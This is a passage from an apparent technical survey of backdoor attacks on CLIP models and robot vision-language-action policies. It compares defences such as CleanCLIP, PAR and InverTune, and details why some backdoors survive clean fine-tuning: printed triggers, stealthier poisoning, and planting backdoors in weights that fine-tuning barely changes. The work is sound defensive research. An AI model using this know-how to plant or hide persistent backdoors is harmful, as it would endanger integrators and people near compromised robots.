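| BadCLIP++ after CleanCLIP | 0.045 | 92% |
| BadCLIP | −0.001 | 42% |
| BadCLIP after CleanCLIP | −0.008 | 39% |

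A cosine of 0.035 is an angle of 88°, nearly a right angle. In a quarter of the batches the cosine was zero or negative, although the theorem would rule out negative values if its conditions held exactly. Slight alignment could add up over a long run, and may explain part of BadCLIP++'s advantage. But BadCLIP's gradients were almost exactly orthogonal on average, and its backdoor still worked 89.6% of the time after CleanCLIP. A backdoor can apparently survive clean training that does not reinforce it, as long as that training does little to weaken it.

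### Poisoned data or control of the training

Who an integrator has to distrust depends on what the attacker must control. Liang and colleagues describe BadCLIP as the work of a malicious supplier who controls the training, but they note that it needs only ordinary CLIP training on poisoned data. The attacker also needs a clean CLIP model to choose the trigger, and OpenAI has published one. BadCLIP++ has two versions, one that only poisons data and one that also changes the training, and tests by Liang and colleagues allow the two to be compared.

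| Attack | What the attacker controls | ASR before | After contrastive loss only | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Data | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |
| BadCLIP with less conspicuous captions | Data | 63.22% | 51.37% | 23.95% |
| BadCLIP++ | Data | 98.92% | 93.41% | 81.13% |
| BadCLIP++ | Data and training | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

An attacker who can only poison data has to give up some resistance to CleanCLIP to make the attack stealthier. Less conspicuous captions made BadCLIP much weaker, and the other changes in BadCLIP++ did not fully restore its resistance. Attackers who controlled the training avoided this tradeoff. The most persistent backdoor therefore requires a dishonest supplier, or someone who alters a model and uploads it again. But an honest supplier that trained on poisoned web data could still pass on a backdoor that survives CleanCLIP more than 80%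 of the time.

Filtering the data would not reliably prevent this. One program that uses a vision-language model to compare pictures with their captions caught 58% of BadCLIP++ pairs, compared with 89% of BadNet pairs, and wrongly flagged 29% of clean pairs. The attacker also does not need to know the victim's architecture. Poisoned pairs prepared with one version of CLIP had a success rate of 98.7% on a version with a vision transformer and 77–86% on three other image–text models, none of which had been cleaned.

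The amount of poison is a more serious obstacle for the attacker. In the main tests, 0.3% of half a million pairs were poisoned, and training started from the finished public model. The same share of the 400 million pairs used to train that model would be 1.2 million. These attacks therefore seem most realistic against a developer that continues CLIP's training on a smaller collection scraped from the web. An attacker needs to do even less to exploit the failure that Verma and colleagues found, because an honest supplier may add the self-supervised loss to improve accuracy, and an ordinary patch trigger is then enough.

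### From digital triggers to printed stickers

All the success rates above come from triggers that software added to image files. In the warehouse, someone would have to print the trigger and stick it on a pallet jack. Liang and colleagues tested printed stickers for BadCLIP++ and several older attacks on fruit, household goods and packages. They photographed them with two phones from different angles, in different light and sometimes partly covered. BadCLIP++ worked in 65.0% of cases and BadNet in 17.9%. The older BadCLIP trigger worked in none, although it had survived CleanCLIP so well in digital images.

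A QR code would hardly stand out on warehouse equipment, so this result is more worrying for an integrator than the digital ones. However, the researchers tested photographs of the stickers only on a backdoored model that had not been fine-tuned afterwards. Cleaning may weaken the backdoor's response to a blurred or tilted copy, so it is unclear whether a printed trigger would still work. They also say they have not examined video or embodied systems, which include robots.

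## Cleansing methods proposed after CleanCLIP

Singh and colleagues got past CleanCLIP with trigger patterns that anyone could draw, so an attacker does not need an optimised trigger like BadCLIP's. They backdoored the public CLIP model, as in their tests of RoCLIP, and changed only the trigger's appearance.

### Stripes, triangles and a watermark

Singh and colleagues replaced the random noise of BadNet and Blended with regular patterns, which they call structured triggers. One is a small patch of coloured stripes, each a pixel wide. The others cover the whole picture with faint stripes, low-contrast triangles or the word "Watermarked" in red.

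On a ResNet-50 encoder, CleanCLIP lowered the attack success rate to 14.5% for the noise patch but only to 62.3% for the striped one. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to CleanCLIP's image alterations, which they think include something like random noise but nothing like stripes or lettering.

Two tests support this. Raising the weight of the self-supervised loss to as much as 1,000 lowered accuracy but barely changed the success rate of the striped patch. Adding stripes to the list of alterations cut the success rate of the striped overlay from 61.8% to 0.1%, but cut the watermark's only from 42.4% to 34.6%. CleanCLIP therefore seems to remove the triggers that its alterations imitate. This explanation is incomplete, though, because on a vision transformer (ViT-B/32) the standard alterations alone cut the striped overlay's success rate from 99.8% to 15.2%, while the triangles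 still succeeded 91.4% of the time.

CleanCLIP weakened the striped-patch backdoor further when Singh and colleagues raised the learning rate by half. The attack's success rate fell to 16.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 53.0% to 49.8%. They attribute the cleaning to the movement of the weights and conclude that the self-supervised loss contributed nothing. That may hold only for structured triggers, since the controls by Verma and colleagues suggest that the loss does help against noise patches.

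### Perturb and Recover

The method that Singh and colleagues propose, Perturb and Recover (PAR), moves the model away from its poisoned state on purpose. It keeps a frozen copy of the supplied model. For each batch of B clean pairs, it measures how far the image vectors have moved from those the frozen copy produces:

$$S_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\lVert \phi(x_n)-\phi_P(x_n)\rVert^2$$

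Here φ is the image encoder in training and φ_P is the frozen one. The captions have a corresponding distance, S_text. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{1}[S_{\text{image}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{image}}+\mathbf{1}[S_{\text{text}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{text}}\right)$$

The CLIP loss keeps images matched with their captions. Subtracting the distances makes the loss fall as the encoders move away from their old positions. Each bracketed condition equals 1 while the distance is at most τ and 0 beyond it, so once an encoder's distance exceeds τ, only the CLIP loss affects that encoder. (This τ is unrelated to the temperature in the CLIP loss.) If S_image is 1.2, S_text is 2.3 and τ is 2.15, the loss is the CLIP loss minus 0.6, and only the image encoder is still pushed away from its old position.

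The vectors have length one, so the distance of 2.15 used in the experiments corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, which means that PAR turns the vector of an ordinary picture by about 94°. In the runs that Singh and colleagues plotted, the CLIP loss rose sharply at first and fell again once the distances reached the threshold.

The loss does not require the model to forget the trigger. If both encoders reversed the sign of every vector, both distances would reach their maximum of 4, but every image-caption similarity would stay the same, including the one between a triggered picture and "banana". PAR works because gradient descent doesn't lead to this solution. Training apparently damages many associations at once and then rebuilds those that the clean data support.

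Singh and colleagues cleaned each model with 250,000 clean pairs. They chose τ so that PAR's clean accuracy roughly matched CleanCLIP's on the ResNet-50 model with the striped patch, then used the same value for the other CLIP models. The table shows the attack success rate on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, before | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32, before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
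| BadNet, noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 89.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| BadNet, striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Blended, noise | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Blended, stripes | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Blended, triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Blended, text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
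| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 | 95.0 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

Clean accuracy fell from 57–60% to 53–56% with either method. PAR caused a similar drop on a ResNet-50 model without a backdoor, from 59.6% to 54.3%.

### Where the striped patch survives

After PAR, the striped patch still worked about half the time. Raising the threshold τ to 2.3 on ViT-B/32 helped only a little, lowering the attack's success rate from 50.1% to 40.6%, but also reduced accuracy from 54.4% to 52.3%. On the same encoder, the triangles succeeded 15.9% of the time in classification after PAR but 91.5% in retrieval, where an attack counts as successful if the target is among the top five captions.

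Some of PAR's advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule, which starts high. On ResNet-50, PAR with CleanCLIP's schedule left attack success rates of 51.5% for the striped patch and 25.4% for the striped overlay, compared with 42.4% and 0.1% with its own schedule. PAR also adds random noise to its training images and blanks out a small area. The striped overlay's success rate was 0.2% with the noise alone and 18.7% with the blanking alone. Noise of that strength hides stripes mixed in at 3%, which may be why PAR works against the faint overlay but much less well against the solid patch. If so, PAR has a milder form of the weakness that Singh and colleagues found in CleanCLIP.

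Singh and colleagues cleaned the ViT-B/32 model using images that an image generator had made from captions. This synthetic data worked better against the patch than real data.

| Cleaning data | ASR, striped patch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real pairs | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7% | 48.0% |

The backdoored model started at 59.8% accuracy, so the best result came with a drop of almost 12 percentage points. Retrieval accuracy stayed level, at 69–71%, which suggests that the synthetic pictures did not simply damage the model more. Generated pictures also come with captions, which helps an integrator that has none. The warehouse company could write descriptions of aisles and generate pictures from them, although nobody has shown that such a narrow set would work as well as a broad one.

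Singh and colleagues tested PAR against an attacker who anticipates it by poisoning a cleaned model a second time. The original backdoored model was then far from the supplied one, so PAR could in principle have moved the model back to it. But PAR reduced the attack's success rate from 98.0% to 0.1%, and accuracy fell to 48.2%. The test was mild, because the trigger was the faint striped overlay, which PAR removes easily, and the attacker had not designed the trigger or the training to resist PAR.

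### InverTune

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a three-step method that constructs a substitute for the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. CleanCLIP and PAR never train on anything designed to act like the trigger.

It begins by looking for the attacker's target class. The software computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change to the pixels that makes the model misclassify as many different pictures as possible. Any wrong class will do. In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong class to reach is usually the attacker's target, because the backdoor has already opened a way to it. InverTune therefore compares the model's answers with and without the perturbation and picks the class whose share rises most:

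$$y_t=\arg\max_y\left(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\right)$$

One BadCLIP model, whose target was "mushroom", gave that label to 6 of 50,000 clean pictures and 48,623 of the perturbed ones, a rise of 97 percentage points. Other attacks produced a weaker signal. With BadEncoder, the target rose by only 4.2 points, though no other class rose by more than 0.6. With WaNet, "mushroom" rose by 26.4 points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 26.0.

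Sun and colleagues offer a proof that the perturbation sends arbitrary pictures to the target class. The proof assumes that the trigger moves every image vector in roughly the same direction, and that this is the most efficient way to make a picture resemble any wrong caption. It therefore assumes most of its conclusion. It fits BadCLIP well but not BadEncoder, where only 5% of the perturbed pictures ended up in the target class.

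The next step reconstructs a trigger for that class. InverTune pastes a pattern t into a picture x through a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$\tilde{x}=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$$

The software adjusts the mask and the pattern to balance four goals: matching the altered picture to the target's caption, keeping its vector near the original's, making it look like the original, and keeping the mask small. The resulting substitute trigger has to work like the attacker's but need not look like it. Across six attacks, the substitutes set off the backdoor in 76–91% of pictures, compared with 80–98% for the real triggers.

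InverTune then compares the image encoder's internal activations with and without the substitute. It selects the layers that differ most and, within them, the group of neurons that reacts most strongly. It changes only these neurons' weights. One part of the loss makes the neurons respond alike to clean and triggered images, and another keeps the similarities between clean images and captions close to those in the supplied model. Training takes 200 steps on a single batch of 64 images, but the whole procedure uses 50,000 images and takes about two hours on one RTX 4090.

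On ResNet-50, InverTune lowered the ASR to about 1% or less for all six attacks. It cut BadCLIP's ASR from 98.4% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. In the same experiments, CleanCLIP left BadCLIP's ASR at 75.2% and PAR left it at 17.8%. When Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction step and tuned the model on the universal perturbation instead, BadCLIP's ASR was still 54.3%.

### When InverTune looks for the wrong class

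The method depends on finding the right class, or one close to it. Sun and colleagues ran the later steps with wrong labels on the model whose target was "mushroom". The final ASR was 1.0% with "agaric", 49.4% with "maillot", and 78.9% with "bee", which they chose at random.

They search ImageNet's 1,000 classes and argue that these are varied enough for at least one to be close to any target. The warehouse attacker's target, "floor marking", has no obvious close match in that list. An integrator would do better to search its own list of object names, especially those its safety filter ignores.

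Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew every detail of the defence. They trained two BadCLIP-style models with an added objective that makes the trigger hard to reconstruct. For one model, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.5% of pictures, but the final tuning still cut the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 0.01%, so a rough reconstruction seems to be enough. Both attacks interfered only with the reconstruction, and InverTune identified the target class each time. An attacker might prevent that by planting a decoy class that the perturbation would lead to first.

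A test on a model with four backdoors is somewhat reassuring about decoys. One round of tuning left three of the backdoors with attack success rates of 21–23%, and a second round brought all four below 2.4%. The integrator would have to know that a second round was needed. InverTune can at least be run as a precaution with little loss of accuracy, since it lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by less than one percentage point.

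### Class-wise prompt tuning

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, also build substitute triggers, but they leave the model's weights unchanged and instead change the captions that CLIP compares with a picture. In a caption such as "a photo of a dog", class-wise prompt tuning replaces the words around "dog" with four learned vectors, using a separate set for each class.

For each clean picture, the software guesses that the attacker's target is the wrong class whose caption the picture matches best. From the pictures of that class, it picks the one whose vector is farthest away. It then searches for a small amount of noise δ that moves the picture v away from itself and towards the chosen picture, by minimising

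$$\mathcal{L}=s\big(f(v+\delta),f(v)\big)-s\big(f(v+\delta),f(v_{\text{pos}})\big)$$

where f is the image encoder, s is the cosine similarity and v_pos is the chosen picture. Unlike InverTune, the method never settles on one target for the whole model, because the guess depends on the picture.

The software then trains the caption vectors on the clean and the noisy pictures. It rewards the correct answer for both, penalises the guessed target for the noisy ones, and moves the probabilities for each noisy picture closer to those for its clean version. It repeats the search for noise as the caption vectors change.

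With 16 labelled pictures per class, this lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 85.2% to 0.4% and left average accuracy at 58.9%. BadCLIP's success rate fell from 98.8% to 0.5%, but it was still 24.7% when the nearest picture was used instead of the farthest.

New captions can separate triggered pictures from real ones only if the model embeds the two in different places, and BadCLIP was designed to bring them together. Kong and colleagues found that BadCLIP's triggered pictures still lie noticeably apart from real pictures of the target class. Sun and colleagues found the same and reported that at most 0.1% of the triggered pictures were nearest to the target class. BadCLIP's resistance to CleanCLIP therefore can't come from a complete overlap with real pictures of bananas, the target class.

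The backdoor remains in the image encoder after prompt tuning, so the method protects only a classifier that uses the tuned prompts and the same list of classes. It does not protect an integrator who later trains a linear probe on the encoder or connects it to a language model. Kong and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the defence. Such an attacker would have reason to push triggered pictures closer to the real ones, since the method relies on the gap between them.

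### RVPT

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, put the learned vectors into the image encoder instead. They observe that small changes to a picture, such as blur or a colour shift, move CLIP's vectors much more than those of a network trained only on ImageNet. They argue that this happens because CLIP has learned many features that a particular task doesn't need, and that a trigger can act through these features.

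RVPT freezes the encoder, a vision transformer, and adds 50 learned vectors to the input of each of its later layers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{d}\cos(c_d,\sigma_d)$$

The first term is the classification loss on labelled pictures. In the second, c_d is the picture's main feature vector at layer d, σ_d is the same vector in the supplied model, and K is the number of layers used. Minimising the second term moves the features away from their values in the supplied model, as PAR does with the final vectors. A feature can then remain only if it helps classify the labelled pictures.

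The vectors RVPT adds make up 0.27% of CLIP's parameters. With 16 labelled ImageNet images per class, RVPT lowered the attack success rate of five attacks to about 0.1% or less, and BadCLIP's from 99.8% to 2.8%, without loss of accuracy. Ordinary prompt tuning, which lacks RVPT's second loss term, left BadCLIP's at 96.7%. The small-scale fine-tuning that integrators usually do is much more like ordinary prompt tuning than like RVPT.

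Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the model classifies triggered pictures correctly, which a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee. For BadCLIP, this accuracy was 4.3% after CleanCLIP and 53.9% after RVPT, close to the 55.3% of a model without a backdoor.

The method's weakness is that the tuned model handles a narrower range of images. Tuning on ordinary ImageNet pictures reduced its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, from 30.8% to 16.8%. BadCLIP's success rate on ImageNet-A was 12.8%. Recognizing unusual objects may require features that are of little use for the tuning pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested only existing attacks and acknowledge that new kinds may get through. An obvious candidate is an attack whose trigger depends on features that the task needs.

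### A segmentation model as a second opinion

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) uses an outside model, FastSAM, to check a backdoored CLIP model for signs of a trigger. CLIP lists the objects it finds in a picture, and FastSAM, which outlines objects, tries to locate each one. The regions FastSAM finds are then cut out, and CLIP names each one separately. If CLIP listed an umbrella, but FastSAM could not locate one and no cut-out looks like one, the method records "umbrella" as a likely sign of a trigger.

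A companion procedure records the real objects in the affected images, builds a set of clean image-text pairs in which those objects are more common, and fine-tunes the model on that set with CleanCLIP's settings. Hossain and colleagues used 100,000 pairs for a model trained on 3 million and 250,000 for the public CLIP model.

The detection step found 87–90% of triggers in tests with 500 or 1,000 backdoored pictures, but it requires the integrator to have pictures that contain the trigger. The warehouse company's archive has none, so the two models would disagree only over ordinary mistakes. A trigger that covers the whole picture could also cause trouble, since every cut-out would contain it and CLIP might classify each one as an umbrella. The attacks that Hossain and colleagues describe are standard ones that predate the defence. An attacker who knew of the defence could choose a target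 that is usually somewhere in the scene, so that FastSAM would confirm the false answer.

### Models larger than CLIP

PAR has worked on larger versions of CLIP. On ViT-L/14, the size that many vision-language models use, it removed the striped-patch backdoor completely, while the backdoor still worked 84.5% of the time after CleanCLIP. PAR also reduced accuracy more, to 65.8% compared with 68.7% for CleanCLIP. Like CleanCLIP, it needs the original text encoder. Prompt tuning by class needs a fixed list of classes, which a model that answers in sentences doesn't have. Sun and colleagues expect InverTune to scale well because it changes few neurons, but they tested it only on CLIP.

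Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors planted through image–caption pairs can still work in larger models. Singh and colleagues believe such backdoors lose their effect there, because larger models discard the text encoder. Zhang and colleagues fitted LLaVA-1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that describes pictures, with a backdoored CLIP image encoder, and the attacker's target appeared in 95.1% of its captions for triggered pictures. CleanCLIP reduced that figure to 23.0%, and RVPT reduced it to zero. But RVPT also made the captions worse, lowering their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 6.2 to 4.5.

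Other researchers have designed methods for large models from the start. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that hides the parts of a picture that most influence the answer, which tends to disable the trigger. The model then answers its own training examples with those parts hidden, and the new answers replace the suspect ones in the training data. Even with 45% of the picture hidden, the models kept about 90% of their performance. The method is more useful to a company that suspects its own fine-tuning data than to one that has received only poisoned weights.

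*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) comes closest to the integrator's problem. Its method, OrthoPurify, fine-tunes a copy of the model for eight steps on 64 clean examples and uses that copy as a stand-in for a clean model. It then edits the matrices of the model's adapter module to remove the directions that the backdoor has taken over. This reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for six attacks on LLaVA and Qwen3-VL.

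Ordinary clean fine-tuning left five of the six attacks with success rates above 83% when LLaVA described photographs. In question answering, it removed the Blended backdoor from Qwen3-VL, reducing the attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean inputs fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Clean data | Weights changed | What it assumes about the trigger | Attacks tested | ASR left |
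|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 250,000 captioned pictures, real or synthetic | Both encoders | Nothing explicit | 8 on ResNet-50, 7 on ViT-B/32 | 0–50% |
| InverTune | 50,000 pictures | Selected neurons in the image encoder | Its target is on a known list, or near a class that is | 6 | About 1% or less |
| Class-wise prompt tuning | 16 labelled pictures per class | None; four new vectors per class | Noise can imitate its effect | 7 | Below 1% |
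| RVPT | 16 labelled pictures per class | None; new vectors equal to 0.27% of parameters | It uses features the task doesn't need | 6 | 0–3% |
| Segmentation model | 100,000–250,000 captioned pictures | Both encoders | It appears in the pictures examined | Standard patch and warping triggers | Detects 87–90% of triggers |
| OrthoPurify | 64 examples | Matrices in the adapter module | It works through removable directions in the adapter | 6 | 0% |

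The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments differ in target, encoder and training. Even the same method against the same attack can give very different results. After CleanCLIP on ResNet-50, BadCLIP's success rate was 40.1% in tests by Singh and colleagues, 75.2% by Sun and colleagues, and 94.4% by Kong and colleagues. Singh and colleagues used the poisoned model released by BadCLIP's designers, who had reported 89.6% on it. Clean accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so better training settings account for the whole difference.

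Results for PAR vary similarly. Singh and colleagues report that it left BadCLIP's success rate at 18.2% on ViT-B/32, while Sun and colleagues report 76.4%. The two groups built the backdoor differently, and Sun and colleagues started PAR at a tenth of the original learning rate because the original settings did not reproduce the published performance on their larger dataset. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune competing ones. An integrator who uses one of these methods as published is therefore more likely to get results like those from competing researchers than those from its inventors.

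InverTune, prompt tuning and RVPT were not tested on the striped patch that half survived PAR. The most similar trigger tested was SIG, a regular wave pattern over the whole image. InverTune and prompt tuning both reduced its success rate to below 1%.

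## Robot policies fine-tuned on clean demonstrations

A company building a robot product usually adapts a supplied model with demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the job correctly, and doesn't check for backdoors. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case in *Inject Once Survive Later*. They put backdoors into base vision-language-action (VLA) models and then fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations, as a customer would. Their attacker controls the model until its release but never sees the customer's data or influences the customer's training.

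### Four backdoors in OpenVLA

The main test used OpenVLA-7B and LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Zhou and colleagues inserted each backdoor while training the model on 90 LIBERO tasks. They then fine-tuned it on four other groups of tasks. Three vary the layout, the objects or the goal, and the fourth, LIBERO-10, has tasks that take longer.

Zhou and colleagues compared four attacks. Their version of BadNet pairs a fixed patch in the camera image with a wrong action. Adversarial-VLA trains the model to move as differently as possible from the correct action when the trigger is in view. BadVLA, from the 2025 paper *BadVLA*, trains the perception part of the model to produce very unusual vectors for triggered images, so that the rest of the model receives input it has not learned to handle. INFUSE, their own attack, keeps the backdoor in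 parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. Its trigger is an everyday object such as a blue mug.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the robot completed after clean fine-tuning. Each cell gives the percentage without the trigger before the arrow and with the trigger after it.

| Tasks | No backdoor | BadNet | Adversarial-VLA | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (layout) | 96.9 → 96.2 | 92.5 → 91.0 | 94.7 → 70.5 | 92.4 → 54.0 | 95.6 → 2.0 |
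| Object | 98.1 → 96.6 | 97.2 → 92.4 | 98.5 → 62.5 | 95.5 → 60.6 | 98.0 → 0.0 |
| Goal | 95.5 → 95.5 | 91.5 → 78.5 | 90.6 → 76.4 | 75.5 → 67.8 | 94.0 → 5.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | 95.1 → 93.2 | 90.5 → 88.6 | 89.2 → 64.5 | 85.0 → 66.4 | 92.2 → 5.4 |
| Average ASR | – | 7.8 | 27.4 | 31.7 | 95.3 |

Clean fine-tuning almost removed BadNet. It greatly weakened Adversarial-VLA and BadVLA but made neither harmless. BadVLA's trigger still cut the success rate on the Spatial tasks from 92.4% to 54.0%. Fine-tuning hardly weakened INFUSE. With its trigger in view, the robot completed at most 5.4% of the tasks in any group. Without the trigger, the robot worked nearly as well as one without a backdoor, so a customer would probably not find the backdoor in acceptance tests.

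### What the success rate counts

A robot can fail at a task in countless ways, so there is no single wrong answer to count. *BadVLA* therefore calculates the attack success rate (ASR) from completed tasks, and Zhou and colleagues use the same formula:

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{b_{t}}{c_{t}}\right)\cdot\frac{b_{0}}{c_{0}}\right)\times 100\%$$

Here b is the success rate of the backdoored model and c that of a model without a backdoor. The subscript t means that the trigger is present, and 0 means that it is absent. For INFUSE on the Spatial tasks, this gives

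$$\left(1-\frac{2.0}{96.2}\right)\times\frac{95.6}{96.9}=0.979\times 0.987=96.6\%$$

The bracketed term measures how many tasks the backdoored model fails because of the trigger. It compares this model with a clean one facing the same trigger, so a task that fails only because a mug is in the way does not count as a success for the attacker. The other fraction lowers the score if the backdoored model has become worse at ordinary tasks, which a customer might notice.

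The formula can also give a positive score to a backdoor that does nothing. In one of the variants that Zhou and colleagues tested, the robot completed 76.0% of the Object tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The ASR was still 15.3%, because the model had become worse in general and the formula compares it with a healthy one. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of a model's own successes that the trigger removes. For the table above, this measure gives averages of 5.7% for BadNet, 27.5% for BadVLA and 96.7% for INFUSE, so the choice of formula does not affect the main finding.

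Both formulas count failed tasks, regardless of how the robot failed. An arm that freezes above the table scores the same as one that swings into a person. A high attack success rate (ASR) therefore doesn't show that the attacker could still make the robot perform a particular harmful movement after the customer fine-tunes the policy.

Other experiments test whether a robot makes the specific movements an attacker chose. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the gripper opens or closes near a position the attacker picked. Its triggers are harmless-looking phrases at the start of the instruction, such as "From the robot's perspective". On a real arm, four kinds of planned failure, including letting go of an object too early, occurred in 93–100% of triggered trials. In *AttackVLA* (2025), robot models carried out a long sequence of actions specified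 by the attacker, including on a real arm. An attacker can therefore control how a robot fails, at least when nobody retrains the model. The main *TrapVLA* experiments include no clean fine-tuning after the attack, so they don't show whether precise control would survive it. Precise control may well be more fragile than the ability to make a task fail, because a slightly altered movement can miss the attacker's chosen position and still cause a failure.

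### Other models and a real arm

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on a physical arm and on two other robot models: π0.5, which generates continuous movements, and SpatialVLA, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. For SpatialVLA, the customer's data came from Bridge, a separate collection of robot demonstrations, and the tests ran in a different simulator.

| Model and test | ASR, BadVLA | ASR, INFUSE |
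|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

In the main test, the attacker's 90 tasks and the customer's tasks came from the same collection, but INFUSE also survived a change of dataset in the SpatialVLA test.

Some individual results differ from the averages. On π0.5, the robot still completed 20.6% of the Spatial tasks with the INFUSE trigger in view. BadVLA, which mostly faded elsewhere, still had an attack success rate of 72.5% on π0.5's Goal tasks. An integrator therefore can't assume that its own training has removed a backdoor, even one that usually fades.

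The real-arm figures need more caution because the robot usually failed even without a backdoor. It completed 46% of attempts to knock an object over, 24% of attempts to cover one with a towel and 18% of attempts to put one in a box, an average of 29.3%. With INFUSE and the trigger, the average was about 5%. In the box task, the ASR of 88.9% reflects a drop in success from 18% to 2%. These results show that a physical object can still set off the backdoor after clean fine-tuning, but they are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a robot reliable enough to sell.

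### Where fine-tuning changes the weights

INFUSE is based on a measurement of how much fine-tuning changes each part of a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean OpenVLA-OFT model on several sets of demonstrations and compared the weights before and after. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with a separate action head, a small network that turns the language model's output into movements. The weights of the vision backbone, the projector and the language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head and of the small network that feeds in the arm's own position.

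A likely reason is that the base model can already recognise mugs and interpret instructions, so a new task mostly requires new movements. If a backdoor depends only on weights that fine-tuning barely changes, the backdoor can barely change either, whatever the direction of the clean gradient.

The ratio compares the average change per weight, and the large parts have far more weights. If the language backbone has 100 times as many weights as the action head and each moves 100 times less, the whole backbone moves a tenth as far as the action head in straight-line distance, which grows with the square root of the number of weights. That is still a small movement, but the gap is much smaller than the per-weight ratio. Small changes to billions of weights can also add up to a real change in behaviour, so Zhou and colleagues measured how far each part's outputs had shifted.

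They then tested whether the backdoor's location explains why it survives. They inserted a backdoor in three ways and fine-tuned each model on clean data.

| Where the attacker put the backdoor | Average ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Only in parts that fine-tuning barely changes | 95.3% |
| In the whole model | 42.2% |
| Only in parts that fine-tuning changes a lot | 10.8% |

If anything, the 10.8% is too high, because it includes the case above in which the trigger did no harm. It would be about 3% by Fu and colleagues' measure. So clean fine-tuning is very effective against a backdoor in the action head.

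The result for the whole model is more surprising, because that backdoor could also use the stable parts. Perhaps the backbone learns to signal that the trigger is present, and the action head learns to respond to that signal with the wrong movement. Rewriting the action head would then break the link between the signal and the movement. If an attacker leaves the action head alone, the whole backdoor has to be in the backbone. Zhou and colleagues do not test this explanation.

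However, a backdoor's location can't fully explain whether it persists. In OpenVLA, BadVLA puts its response to the trigger in the visual feature projector, which Zhou and colleagues count among the stable parts, but it still lost most of its effect in their test. One difference is that INFUSE trains on demonstrations of the attacker's chosen behaviour, while BadVLA only makes the features of triggered images unlike those the rest of the model normally receives. Clean fine-tuning may teach the rest of the model to handle unusual features better, even if the projector barely changes.

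Fine-tuning had some effect on INFUSE. Zhou and colleagues plotted the arm's path with the trigger present and found that the customer's fine-tuning had moved it partway back to normal, though the arm still strayed far enough to fail.

### Which weights the customer trained

Zhou and colleagues measured small changes in the backbone, so their fine-tuning must have reached it in some form. But the main text does not specify whether the simulated customer trained every weight or used LoRA adapters, what the learning rate was, or how long training lasted.

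If the customer put adapters on the backbone and trained the action head in full, the difference in how much their weights changed would partly reflect those settings rather than a lasting property of the model. An integrator who trained everything at a higher learning rate might then weaken INFUSE more, since high rates seemed to help fine-tuning on labelled images remove backdoors. Zhou and colleagues do not report testing several learning rates.

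The ablation is a clearer warning for integrators who train less of the model. Fine-tuning mainly the action head would probably overwrite a backdoor there, but it would leave one in the vision or language backbone almost unchanged.

### A contrary result for BadVLA

*BadVLA* reports its own fine-tuning test, in which the backdoor persisted far more than in the test by Zhou and colleagues. The researchers backdoored a model on one group of LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned it for the other three groups. They repeated this for all four groups, giving 12 combinations of old and new tasks. The ASR on the new tasks ranged from 71.2% to 100% and averaged about 93%. The same attack averaged 31.7% in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

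The backdoor in the *BadVLA* test was even stronger than these figures suggest. All 12 rates match what the formula gives if the robot never completed a task with the trigger in view. The lowest ASR, 71.2%, is the fine-tuned model's 70.0% completion rate without the trigger divided by a clean model's 98.3%. It was low because the fine-tuned model was mediocre at its new tasks even without the trigger.

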